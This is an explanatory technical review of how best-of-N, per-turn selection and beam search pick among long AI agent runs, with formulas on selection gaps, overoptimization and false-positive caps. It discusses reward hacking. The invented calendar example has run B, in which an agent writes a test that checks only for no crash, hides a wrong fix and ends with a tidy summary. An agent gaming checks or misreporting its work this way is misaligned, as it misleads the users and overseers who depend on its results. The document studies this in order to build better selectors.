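# Reliability of best-of-N and beam-style selection over long agent trajectories

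## What does it mean to select among an agent's candidate actions or runs?

Best-of-N selection is a method for improving an AI model's output without retraining it. The model produces N candidates, a second model or a fixed rule scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. An agent produces a long chain of actions rather than a short answer, so the system can choose among finished chains, single actions, or chains still in progress.

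An agent is a language model plus the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. A turn is one action and the observation that follows. For example, the agent opens a file, runs a shell command or clicks a button, then reads the result. A trajectory, or run, is the full sequence of turns in one attempt at a task. Runs can be long. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), two unaided agents averaged 65 to 70 turns on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

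The generator is the model that proposes actions or produces runs. The selector scores or compares these candidates and picks one. Its proxy score stands in for true success, which is whether the agent did the task as intended, and can be wrong. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent says at the end of its run that it has booked the flight, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. A selector that reads only the transcript has to rely on the agent's statement because it can't check the database.

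Experimenters mostly approximate true success with hidden tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects, each problem comes with some tests that fail until the bug is fixed and others that must keep passing, and the agent sees none of them. Such tests reject some working fixes and accept some inadequate ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of 138 audited problems, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently. Often the tests were so narrow that they rejected working fixes. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the projects reviewed AI-written fixes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for the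 maintainers' own inconsistency. A benchmark's success rate is therefore also a proxy for true success, though one that the selector does not see.

### Why several attempts beat one

Long tasks are hard to complete because the chance of failure accumulates with each step. If each of T steps succeeds independently with probability q, and no failed step is repaired, a run succeeds with probability q^T. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) uses q = 0.8 as an illustration, which gives an agent an 11% chance of getting through ten steps. Even q = 0.99 gives only 49% over 70 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that when q is already high, a small increase in q greatly improves the chance of completing a long task. Raising q from 0.99 to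 0.995 increases the chance of completing 70 steps from 49% to 70%, which is the basic argument for using extra computation on each action.

Real agents deviate from the formula because they sometimes repair their mistakes and sometimes build on them. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares ten models on tasks of growing length. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula predicts 33.0% (the fourth power of 75.8%). This is consistent with agents tending to stick with a wrong hypothesis once they form one. The average over all ten models fell less than the formula predicts, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to 34%. So q^T roughly explains why long runs fail, but it does not reliably predict how often they do.

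The argument for repeating whole runs is simpler. If a run succeeds on a given task with probability p, then N independent runs contain at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. A task with p = 0.25 yields a success somewhere in five runs 76% of the time, and in ten runs 94% of the time. Pass@N is the share of a benchmark's tasks on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. (It says nothing about consistency. An agent with p = 0.75 succeeds at least once in three runs 98% of the time, but succeeds in all three only 42% of the time.)

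The formula holds for individual tasks but not for averages across tasks. If an agent always solves half the tasks on a benchmark and never solves the other half, its pass@1 and pass@1000 are both 50%. Actual benchmarks fall between this case and one in which every task is equally hard. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that succeeded in 51.02% of its runs on terminal tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, three runs per task would have produced at least one success on 88% of the tasks, but they did so on 67.35%. The headroom can still be very large. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the runs of all agents on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard and found at least one success on 98.9% of the tasks, although a pool from many agents is more varied than N runs of a single generator.

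### Three procedures

In best-of-N over complete runs, the generator attempts the task N times, each in a fresh copy of the environment. The selector then scores the N finished trajectories, and the system submits the result of the top one. Zainullina and colleagues call this trajectory selection. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel. The selector chooses once, using the full record of each run, including any tests the agent ran. But because it chooses only after the runs have finished, it has no good run to pick if all N went wrong on their fifth turn.

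Best-of-N at every turn moves the decision inside the run:

1. The generator reads the history so far (the task, the earlier actions and what came back) and samples N candidate actions.
2. The selector picks one of them.
3. The system executes that action alone, adds it and the resulting observation to the history, and discards the other candidates.
4. The cycle repeats until the agent submits its work or runs out of time or context.

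Selecting among candidate actions requires only one environment, because the rejected actions never run. This also means the selector has to judge each command before its effects are known, dozens of times in a run.

Beam search keeps W unfinished runs at once. At each step it extends each run in M ways, scores all W × M results and keeps the best W. When the runs are complete, it picks one of them. The method came to agents from text generation and mathematical reasoning, where a step is a line of argument. In one experiment, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept four partial solutions to a mathematics problem and extended each in 4, 8 or 12 ways, so the selector ranked 16, 32 or 48 candidates at every step. With W = 1 the search becomes greedy, as *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes. Best-of-N at every turn is close to that special case because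 it commits to one continuation and discards the alternatives.

### Environments that cannot branch

Keeping two continuations of the same beginning only requires copying some text when the task is a mathematics problem, but for an agent it requires copying a computer. If two of the W survivors continue from the same parent, the system needs two copies of the parent's environment, each exactly as the parent left it.

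Agents often work in environments that do not allow rollback or copying. Zainullina and colleagues call an environment non-serializable if a system cannot save and restore its state at an arbitrary step and every action changes that state in place, perhaps irreversibly. Beam search with more than one survivor is impossible there, and so is Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps returning to earlier states. Best-of-N over complete runs still works because it needs only fresh starts, and best-of-N at every turn still works because it never branches. In *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, Li and Tao (2026) tested best-of-N, beam search and tree search on agents that sent read-only queries to a database, since those agents could branch freely. On Terminal-Bench, where each command alters the file system, they could run only best-of-N.

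The standard example is the Docker container, an isolated Linux environment where coding agents usually work. A tool called CRIU can save a running container to disk. But according to Zainullina and colleagues, it is not guaranteed to preserve shared memory or the channels between processes, and background processes may come back with new process IDs and broken links to their parent processes. The alternative is to start a fresh container and replay every action up to the desired point. Replay is slow when the actions include compiling or testing, and it may not reach the same state, because process timing, the clock and outside systems will have changed.

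Newer systems have weakened this example a good deal. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that one agent step changes only a small part of a sandbox, so it stores just the changes. It saves files and running processes together, because if only the files were restored, a running process would still refer to files that no longer exist. It saves a state in about 11 milliseconds and returns to one in about 2, whereas copying files and replaying actions took 14.2 seconds. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) clones an entire running container without administrator rights. For a chip-design program, this cut the time per copy from 86.5 seconds to about one. Inside a sandbox, then, non-serializability is now mostly a limit of the tools in use.

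Outside the sandbox, an action's effects remain. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which a system can always cut back, from the state of the world, which it can restore only in part. For example, a web agent that submits an order has changed someone else's database. *WebOperator* (2025) describes a tree search for web agents that discards all earlier states after such an action and starts a new tree from the current state. Fresh starts can also be unavailable. Bhandari and colleagues point out that when an agent works on a user's own machine, that machine is the sandbox, and it is unclear where N copies would come from. Best-of-N at every turn does not require these copies.

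### Kinds of selector

An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete solution. Researchers train it on solutions or preferences, and it suits selection among finished runs. A process reward model scores individual steps, which beam search requires because it ranks unfinished runs. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) argues that agents in long tasks need step-level scores because a single score at the end gives too little guidance on the many decisions before it. *VeriGate* (2026) objects that a process reward model is itself learned and has no ground truth to check its scores against when it is used, so it can be biased or badly calibrated.

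An action-value critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected reward if the agent takes action a in state s and the generator continues from there. If success earns 1, failure earns 0, and rewards are not discounted for delay, Q is the probability that the run will succeed. Q depends on the generator, so a good action that needs careful follow-up can have a low Q with a weak generator and a high Q with a strong one. Zainullina and colleagues trained their critic on 80,000 trajectories, each labeled as a success or failure. They could use it for both forms of best-of-N because its Q estimate for a run's last action is a prediction of the run's outcome.

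The critic also lets us define a good choice precisely. If V(s) is the generator's average prospects in state s, then the advantage of action a, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much a raises or lowers them. Bhandari and colleagues prove that selection at every turn does at least as well as the unaided generator if the chosen actions have a non-negative advantage on average over the states the agent then visits. The selector can therefore choose badly at some turns, as long as its good choices make up for them.

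A prompted judge is an ordinary language model instructed to evaluate the candidates. It needs no training, but its scores are coarse. Kwok and colleagues found that when a judge answers with a whole-number score, it gives two terminal runs the same score in 27% of comparisons. They instead average all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose the judge puts 60% on a score of 15 and 40% on 16 for one run, and 90% and 10% for another. Its whole-number score would be 15 for both runs, but the weighted averages are 15.4 and 15.1.

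When the candidates are code, a system can also run them. In CodeMonkeys, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, the three candidate patches that pass the most model-written tests go on to a further selection stage. All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* combines tests with a trained critic. From up to five attempts, the system discards patches that break existing behaviour or don't fix the reported bug, then picks the remaining patch with the highest critic score. A wrong patch is less likely to pass tests than to convince a reader, but tests written by a model may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task as the patch. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies this problem with coding prompts that contain a false premise, and measures how often the verifier's own tests include an input that contradicts the premise.

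A system can present candidates to any selector in different ways. Kang and colleagues compare the options for eight candidate actions. Pointwise scoring uses a separate call to the selector for each action, and the eight scores must share a common scale even when one action inspects a file and another edits it. Pairwise comparison requires only an easier judgement, which of two actions is better, but eight candidates make 28 pairs. Listwise selection needs a single call, in which the selector must compare all eight actions at once.

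Some methods reduce these drawbacks. Kwok and colleagues first compare each candidate with two neighbours, placing it first in one prompt and second in the other so that any preference for a position cancels out. They then compare all candidates with only the k leaders. For 20 runs and k = 3, this takes 74 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 190. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) combines two of the formats in its training prompt. A teacher model sees all the candidate actions and picks the best, but it must explain and score each one separately because the smaller model that learns from it will see them one at a time.

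### The selection gap

A perfect selector would achieve a success rate equal to pass@N, while a random pick among the N runs would achieve pass@1 on average. Real selectors usually fall between the two. The selection gap is pass@N minus the success rate of the runs the selector picks. Suppose an agent makes three runs at each of twenty tasks and 27 of the 60 runs succeed, so pass@1 is 45%. Sixteen of the tasks have at least one successful run, so pass@3 is 80%. The selector picks a successful run on twelve tasks, for a success rate of 60%. The selection gap is then 20 percentage points, and selection has gained 15 of a possible 35 points over a random pick.

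The selected success rate equals pass@N multiplied by the share of solvable cases (those with at least one success in the pool) in which the selector picks a success. Drawing more runs cannot lower pass@N, but it may lower the selector's share, since a larger pool usually contains more wrong runs too. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports pass@k as an upper bound that no one can reach at deployment, alongside the result of a practical selector that uses features such as step count and solution length.

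In an invented example of a selector going wrong, a calendar program crashes when a user enters 29 February 2028, and an agent makes three attempts at a fix.

| Run | What the agent did | Proxy score | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Corrected the leap-year rule in a shared module; stopped with a one-line note | 0.74 | Pass |
| B | Caught the error and returned 28 February instead; wrote a test that the program no longer crashes; ended with a clear summary | 0.91 | Fail |
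| C | Edited the wrong file and ran out of context | 0.20 | Fail |

The selector picks run B, which is wrong. On this task pass@3 is 1, the selected result scores 0, and a random pick would have been right one time in three. Run B passes its own test because that test checks only for a crash, not for the correct date. A test that checked that the result was 29 February would have caught the error.

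Kwok and colleagues describe a similar pair of real runs. The task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its results, and both runs produced a faster query. In the correct run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs line by line. In the other, it built a new database and never checked the results against the real one. The judge noticed the flaw but described it mildly, and rounding to a whole-number score can easily erase such a slight preference.

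When a system selects among complete runs, a successful run that it passes over, such as run A, stays in the pool, where a better selector could still find it. If the system had selected at every turn instead, it would have chosen between candidate actions that included opening the shared module and catching the error. Run A would never have existed if the system had chosen to catch the error. There is also no record of which single actions are correct, so the gap can't be computed directly. Kang and colleagues instead estimated how much a better selector could help by substituting a far stronger model as the selector and measuring how many more runs succeeded.

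Run B raised the proxy score without raising true success, which is characteristic of reward hacking, whether or not the agent intended it. This happened because the selector gave too much weight to a tidy ending. With thirty runs to choose from instead of three, there would have been ten times as many chances of finding one like B.

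## When does drawing more candidates make the chosen one worse?

A candidate can rank first because it is good or, like run B in the calendar example, because its score is too high. The highest of N noisy scores is therefore usually an overestimate, even if the selector's errors average zero across all candidates. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually exceeds the item's value.

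Suppose a candidate's proxy score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 scores averages 2.18 above the mean. Half the variance in scores is noise, so the chosen candidate's true quality averages only 1.09 above the mean, and the score overstates that quality by 1.09. With 100 candidates, the top score averages 3.55 above the mean and the overstatement grows to 1.77. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement as (1 − h²)σκ, where h² is the share of score variance due to true quality, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates.

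The true quality of the chosen candidate also rose in this example, from 1.09 to 1.77, so an inflated score doesn't prove that selection has done harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that with this kind of noise, true quality always rises along with the proxy score. A constant error is also harmless, because a selector that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the candidates correctly (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*).

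Drawing more candidates makes the choice worse only if errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose that 70% of an agent's runs get a low score, and 20% of these succeed. Another 28% get a high score, and 80% of these succeed. The remaining 2% get a top score, but only 10% of these succeed, because in most of them, as in run B, the agent hides the error and ends with a tidy summary. The system picks at random from the highest score band that contains any runs.

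| Runs drawn | Chance that the pool contains a top-scored run | Chance that the chosen run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 37% |
| 2 | 4% | 48% |
| 8 | 15% | 66% |
| 20 | 33% | 57% |
| 50 | 64% | 35% |
| 100 | 87% | 19% |

Up to eight runs, drawing more mainly replaces low-scored runs with high-scored ones. Beyond eight, it mainly finds misleading runs. The success rate eventually falls to 10%, well below that of a single run, while the average proxy score keeps rising. This is usually called overoptimization.

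### The rise-and-fall law

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this pattern carefully. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the ground truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. They then ran best-of-N with a proxy model as the selector and scored the chosen answers with the gold model.

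They plotted the gold score against KL divergence, a measure of how far selection moves the output distribution away from what the generator produces unaided. For best-of-N this depends only on N:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Ten candidates give 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), 1,000 give 5.9 and 60,000 give 10. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

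R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with N up to 1,000, then tested it with N up to 60,000, and it held.

The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The decline is slow because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of N. If the gain peaked at 100 candidates, it would return to zero at about five million. Gao and colleagues attribute β, and therefore the decline, mostly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. Increasing the generator's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

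The law describes single answers to written instructions, and it treats another model's score as the true quality of each answer. Gao and colleagues also warn that the law may not hold for generators that can deliberately manipulate the selector.

They found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the selector and K is the KL divergence. Beyond K ≈ log M, the selector provides no more information, and further selection risks overoptimization. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. Over that 500-fold range of training data,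 √log M rises by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, but log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

### The hacking threshold

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve with one peak. Khalaf and colleagues try to prove that there can be only one. They rank all possible outputs by proxy score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. Best-of-N then returns an output at percentile u with density N·u^(N−1), which shifts towards 1 as N grows. Their theorem covers any selection method with a strength parameter θ, such as N, under three conditions:

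1. Raising θ shifts probability from lower to higher scores, for every pair of scores (strict total positivity of order 2).
2. The derivative of the log density with respect to θ is continuous and strictly increases with the score.
3. The true reward is bounded and non-negative.

Best-of-N meets the first two conditions. By the theorem, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as θ rises or has exactly one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues call that point the hacking threshold when it is a peak. Which case applies depends on how the true reward changes with the score at the two ends of the score range. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, there is a peak. If it rises at both ends, more candidates always help. It can also fall at both ends, or fall at the bottom and rise at the top.

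The theorem is false when stated this broadly. Suppose that outputs between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles by proxy score are correct, that the top one in a million are also correct, and that all others are wrong. This example meets all three conditions, yet best-of-N succeeds about 10% of the time with one candidate, 95% with 50, 1% with 5,000 and almost always with ten million, so the success rate has two turning points. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with θ. The conclusion does hold for best-of-N if the true reward, plotted against the proxy score, has at most one turning point, as in the table above. That assumption is plausible for many selectors, but it needs to be checked.

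The experiments show the single peak in practice. In the first, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and designed a flawed proxy that equalled the true reward except among the top-scored responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. As more candidates were drawn, the true reward rose and then collapsed. Even when the flaw affected only the top 5% of responses, a softer selection rule beat plain best-of-N by 10% from about 50 candidates onward.

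The second experiment had no built-in flaw. The researchers trained small proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs labeled by a gold model, in some runs with 25% of the labels wrong, then used them to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the gold model's score for the chosen response rose to a peak and then fell as N grew. With others, it fell from the start, so the best N was 1. HedgeTune, the paper's method for finding the threshold, requires true rewards for a sample of outputs.

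### Why small pools do not predict large ones

On most agent tasks a run either succeeds or fails, so the accuracy of best-of-N can be described exactly. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that this accuracy, on a given task, depends only on the generator's success rate p and the selector's ROC curve. To draw this curve, we gradually lower a threshold on the selector's score. At each threshold we plot the share of correct candidates that score above it (the true positive rate, or TPR) against the share of wrong ones that do (the false positive rate, or FPR). The curve starts at the origin, where the threshold is so strict that nothing passes, and ends where everything passes.

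Writing T(F) for the TPR at false positive rate F, the accuracy is

1 − (1 − p)·N·∫ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, with ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and ψ(F) is the share of candidates that fall below the threshold. If the curve is concave, meaning that it gets steadily flatter, accuracy never falls as N grows. Best-of-N can get worse only if the curve has a dent, a range of scores where candidates are right less often than at some lower range. The top band in the table is such a dent.

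Small and large pools depend on different parts of the curve. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy by p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the area under the whole curve, or equivalently the chance that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one. With very many candidates only the highest scores matter, and accuracy tends to

T′(0)·p / (T′(0)·p + 1 − p)

where T′(0) is the slope of the curve at the origin. (If some correct candidates outscore every wrong one, the limit is 100%.)

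Suppose we give the runs in the table to a different selector. It also puts 2% of runs in its top band, but 95% of those succeed, and runs in its low band succeed slightly less often to compensate. With two runs, the new selector picks a successful one 50% of the time and the old selector 48%, a difference that few experiments could detect. With 100 runs, the rates are 93% and 19%. Dorner and colleagues prove that, however large the pools already tested, if a selector's accuracy tends to a limit below 100%, some other selector would give almost the same results on those pools but eventually fall towards zero as pools grow, and another would rise towards 100%. Knowing that the accuracy curve is concave rules out the fall but still gives no useful upper limit on accuracy.

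Their experiments support this. They drew 1,000 answers to each of several school mathematics questions, estimated each selector's curve, and predicted its accuracy very precisely. On one question, the selectors performed almost identically with up to three candidates but diverged with more. Across all of GSM8K, a benchmark of such questions, selectors with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well at low compute, but a gap opened as the number of candidates grew.

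Agent experiments have shown similar divergence, though with much smaller pools. *SWE-World* (2026) compares three trained selectors on the same agent's runs on SWE-bench Verified. All start from 55.0% with one run. With eight runs, one selector reaches 68.2%, while the others reach 59.4% and 59.6%. One of the weaker two levels off at about five runs, and the other fluctuates after three. *FineVerify* (2026) increases the number of runs by web-search agents from 4 to 16 and finds that selection by a single overall score improves at first, then stalls or improves slowly. Neither result is a collapse like the one in the table. At 16 runs the KL divergence is only 1.8 nats, so a selector would do visible damage only if it overrated fairly common runs. At the pool sizes agent developers can usually run, extra candidates are more likely to waste computation than to make the chosen one worse.

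### False positives cap accuracy at any budget

A test suite does not rank the candidates that pass, and the one the system submits may be wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that this limits accuracy however much computation is available. Drawing again can replace a candidate that fails the tests, but it cannot make a passing candidate more likely to be correct.

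Stroebl and colleagues measured how often solutions that pass thin tests are correct, using HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python problems. Extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests. The researchers used at least 200 solutions per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests and counted them as correct if they also passed the extended ones. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those accepted. For several models, even the accepted solutions were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so unlimited resampling could not have closed the gap.

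The number of attempts matters more when wrong submissions are penalized. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to a correct submission, 0 to no submission, and a penalty of between 0 and 8 to a wrong one, and treated computation as free. The best limit on attempts was often below ten, and at a penalty of 4 it was five or fewer for all four models. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. The optimum varied a good deal between models. For Code Llama, the share of wrong submissions rose so gradually that many more attempts were worthwhile at low penalties.

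Although each attempt is a fresh draw, later ones are riskier because the agent needs many attempts mainly on hard problems. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B. An attempt is correct 87% of the time on the 58% of problems that are easy, and 13% of the time on the rest. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. A solution accepted on the first attempt is then wrong 16% of the time. This rises to 42% on the second attempt and 58% on the third, because by then almost all the problems still without an accepted solution are hard. If a wrong submission loses as much as a correct one gains, the agent does best to stop after two attempts.

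This is a different kind of harm from overoptimization. The share of problems solved never falls with more attempts. What falls is the reliability of the additional submissions. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for a single task. Let s = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR be the chance that the selector accepts a random candidate. If the system draws N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random, it succeeds with probability

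(p·TPR / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that the selector accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as N grows. Their product therefore cannot exceed the first factor. With few candidates, the formula gives nearly the same result as it would for a selector that never accepts a wrong one, so a small trial may not reveal the cap.

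Running the selector again may not raise the cap, because its errors repeat. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote lowers the cap if it raises the false-positive rate (FPR) by a larger factor than the true-positive rate (TPR). For example, if a vote raises TPR from 0.80 to 0.90 and FPR from 0.10 to 0.15, the cap at p = 0.3 falls from 77% to 72%. Real judges met the condition for a lower cap on the mathematics problems, but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

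Stroebl and colleagues ran their experiments on short functions, with human-written tests as the selector. An agent usually has to rely on a model's judgement or on model-written tests, which can also reject correct work. The argument still applies to any selector that sometimes accepts a wrong run.

### The cap falls as tasks get longer

Suppose a system keeps running an agent until the selector accepts a run, then submits that run. Its accuracy is

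p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Longer tasks lower p, the probability that a run is correct. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and the agent never corrects a mistake, p is 0.98 raised to the number of steps. The table assumes a selector that accepts 95% of correct runs and 10% of wrong ones at every task length.

| Steps | Chance that a run succeeds (p) | Cap on accuracy | Average runs until acceptance |
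|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% | 1.3 |
| 30 | 55% | 92% | 1.8 |
| 60 | 30% | 80% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 13% | 59% | 4.7 |
| 150 | 5% | 33% | 7.1 |
| 250 | 0.6% | 6% | 9.5 |

Between 60 and 150 steps, the cap falls from about 80% to about 33%, although the selector is equally good at both lengths. Correct runs are so rare at 150 steps that the wrong runs the selector accepts outnumber them. The selector multiplies the odds of success by TPR/FPR, which is 9.5 here. This raises the odds from 0.42 to 4 at 60 steps, but only from 0.05 to about 0.5 at 150 steps. To keep the cap at 80% at 150 steps, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.2%. On longer tasks, it would have to halve about every 34 additional steps.

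A developer who looked only at pass@N would wrongly conclude that resampling was working well. With 30 runs of the 150-step task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 77%, but by Iyengar's formula the chance of submitting a correct one is only 32%.

The calculation assumes that failed steps are never repaired. If the agent catches and fixes half of its errors, the effective success rate per step is 99%, p at 150 steps is 22%, and the cap is 73% instead of 33%. The average success of the ten models in *Beyond pass@1* fell less than the no-repair formula predicts, so their average decline would be milder than the table shows.

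It also assumes that the true and false positive rates stay constant. If the false positive rate doubled to 20% at 150 steps, the cap would be 19%, and if it halved to 5%, the cap would be 49%. The true positive rate matters less: lowering it to 80% only reduces the cap to 29%. Either rate could rise or fall with length, because a long transcript gives a selector more to overlook, but a failed run may also leave more evidence of trouble. Iyengar finds, on three sets of coding problems, that the false positive rate also rises with the generator's capability, so a larger share of a stronger generator's wrong solutions pass.

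Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, which lowers the average cap. Suppose half of the 150-step tasks have twice the average success rate and the agent can never solve the other half. The cap is then 50% on the first group and zero on the second, because every run the selector accepts there is wrong. The average cap is 25%.

The table holds the selector's threshold fixed, but a selector that gives graded scores can be stricter. If it accepted only half of the correct runs but just 1% of the wrong ones, the cap at 150 steps would rise to 72%, and each submission would take about 30 runs instead of seven. How high the cap can rise depends on the slope of the ROC curve at the origin, which also sets the limit for best-of-N. A selector with a dent in that part of the curve gets worse as it becomes stricter.

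If a selector chooses individual actions and multiplies the odds of success at each step by 2.7, the per-step success rate rises from 98% to 99.25%, and a run of 150 steps succeeds 33% of the time. A selector of whole runs would need to multiply the odds of success by 9.5 to match that result. The step-level selector needs a smaller multiplier, but it would have to maintain it at all 150 steps.

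## Which selection rules limit reward hacking?

Plain best-of-N always picks the highest-scored candidate, even when the selector overrates it. A system can instead choose less greedily, limit N, or lower scores that are likely to be unreliable. Researchers have tested these rules almost entirely on single answers, such as solutions to school mathematics problems. The rules' assumptions may not hold for an agent's run of 70 turns, so they matter as much as the test results.

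### Inference-time pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe a selector by ε², its mean squared error over the generator's ordinary outputs. A small ε² still leaves room for large errors on rare outputs. They then compare the generator with a better policy by a coverage coefficient C, the average over the better policy's outputs of

(probability under the better policy) / (probability under the generator)

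A large C means that the generator rarely produces what the better policy produces. On a pass-or-fail task where a fraction p of the generator's runs succeed, a policy that produces only those successful runs has C = 1/p, so C is 20 if 5% of runs succeed.

With rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of the better policy by at most about C/N + √(Nε²), ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks as good outputs enter the pool. The second grows because best-of-N makes rare, high-scored outputs up to N times as likely, and ε² hardly limits the errors on those outputs. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow with √N. Even with the best N, the worst-case loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible rule achieves √(Cε²). That rule still needs a more accurate selector on longer tasks, because if C = 1/p, ε² must fall in proportion to p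 to keep the loss constant.

Their own rule, InferenceTimePessimism, achieves this optimum. It gives each output a weight

w = max(0, (score − c) / β)

where the developer sets β and the system sets c so that the weights average 1 over the N candidates. The system then goes through the candidates one by one, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. The weight rises only linearly with the score and cannot exceed about 1/β, so a rare overrated output stays fairly rare however large N is.

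In the earlier invented example, the agent's top-scored 2% of runs seldom succeed. If its low, high and top scores are 0.3, 0.8 and 1, the pessimistic rule with β = 0.1 picks a high-scored run 90% of the time and a top-scored one 10% of the time. It then succeeds 73% of the time for any large N, whereas plain best-of-N reached 66% at eight runs and fell to 19% at 100. But with β = 0.01, the pessimistic rule succeeds only 49% of the time. The developer therefore has to find the right β instead of the right N, and the right β depends on C and ε.

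Huang and colleagues tested pessimism on GSM8K, on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, and on parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. With Phi-3-Mini as the generator and OASST, a small reward model, as the selector, plain best-of-8,192 lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest selector, plain best-of-N did slightly better, gaining 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, even though pessimism used the best β in each case. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks are scored pass-or-fail, and their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal under such scoring. Most agent benchmarks are also pass-or-fail, so pessimism would probably help more on them by protecting against too large an N than by raising peak accuracy.

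*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) disputes the use of average reward to compare selection rules. It instead uses win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats a comparison answer. It proves that the pessimistic weighting can do much worse on this measure than a simpler rule that selects from a top fraction of the scores. For the invented agent, a random pick from the top 30% of runs succeeds 75% of the time, but one from the top 2% succeeds only 10% of the time, so this rule also needs tuning.

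### Tuning the strength of selection

Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows, the rule approaches plain best-of-N. The developer has to set both N and λ.

Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, an alternative with one parameter. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many candidates. For a given average proxy score, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible. However, this efficiency applies only to the proxy score and doesn't protect against a bad selector. Best-of-Poisson makes the very highest-scored outputs μ + 1 times as likely as they are without selection, exactly as best-of-N does with μ + 1 candidates. For the invented agent, Best-of-Poisson reaches its highest success rate,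 65%, at an average of nine runs.

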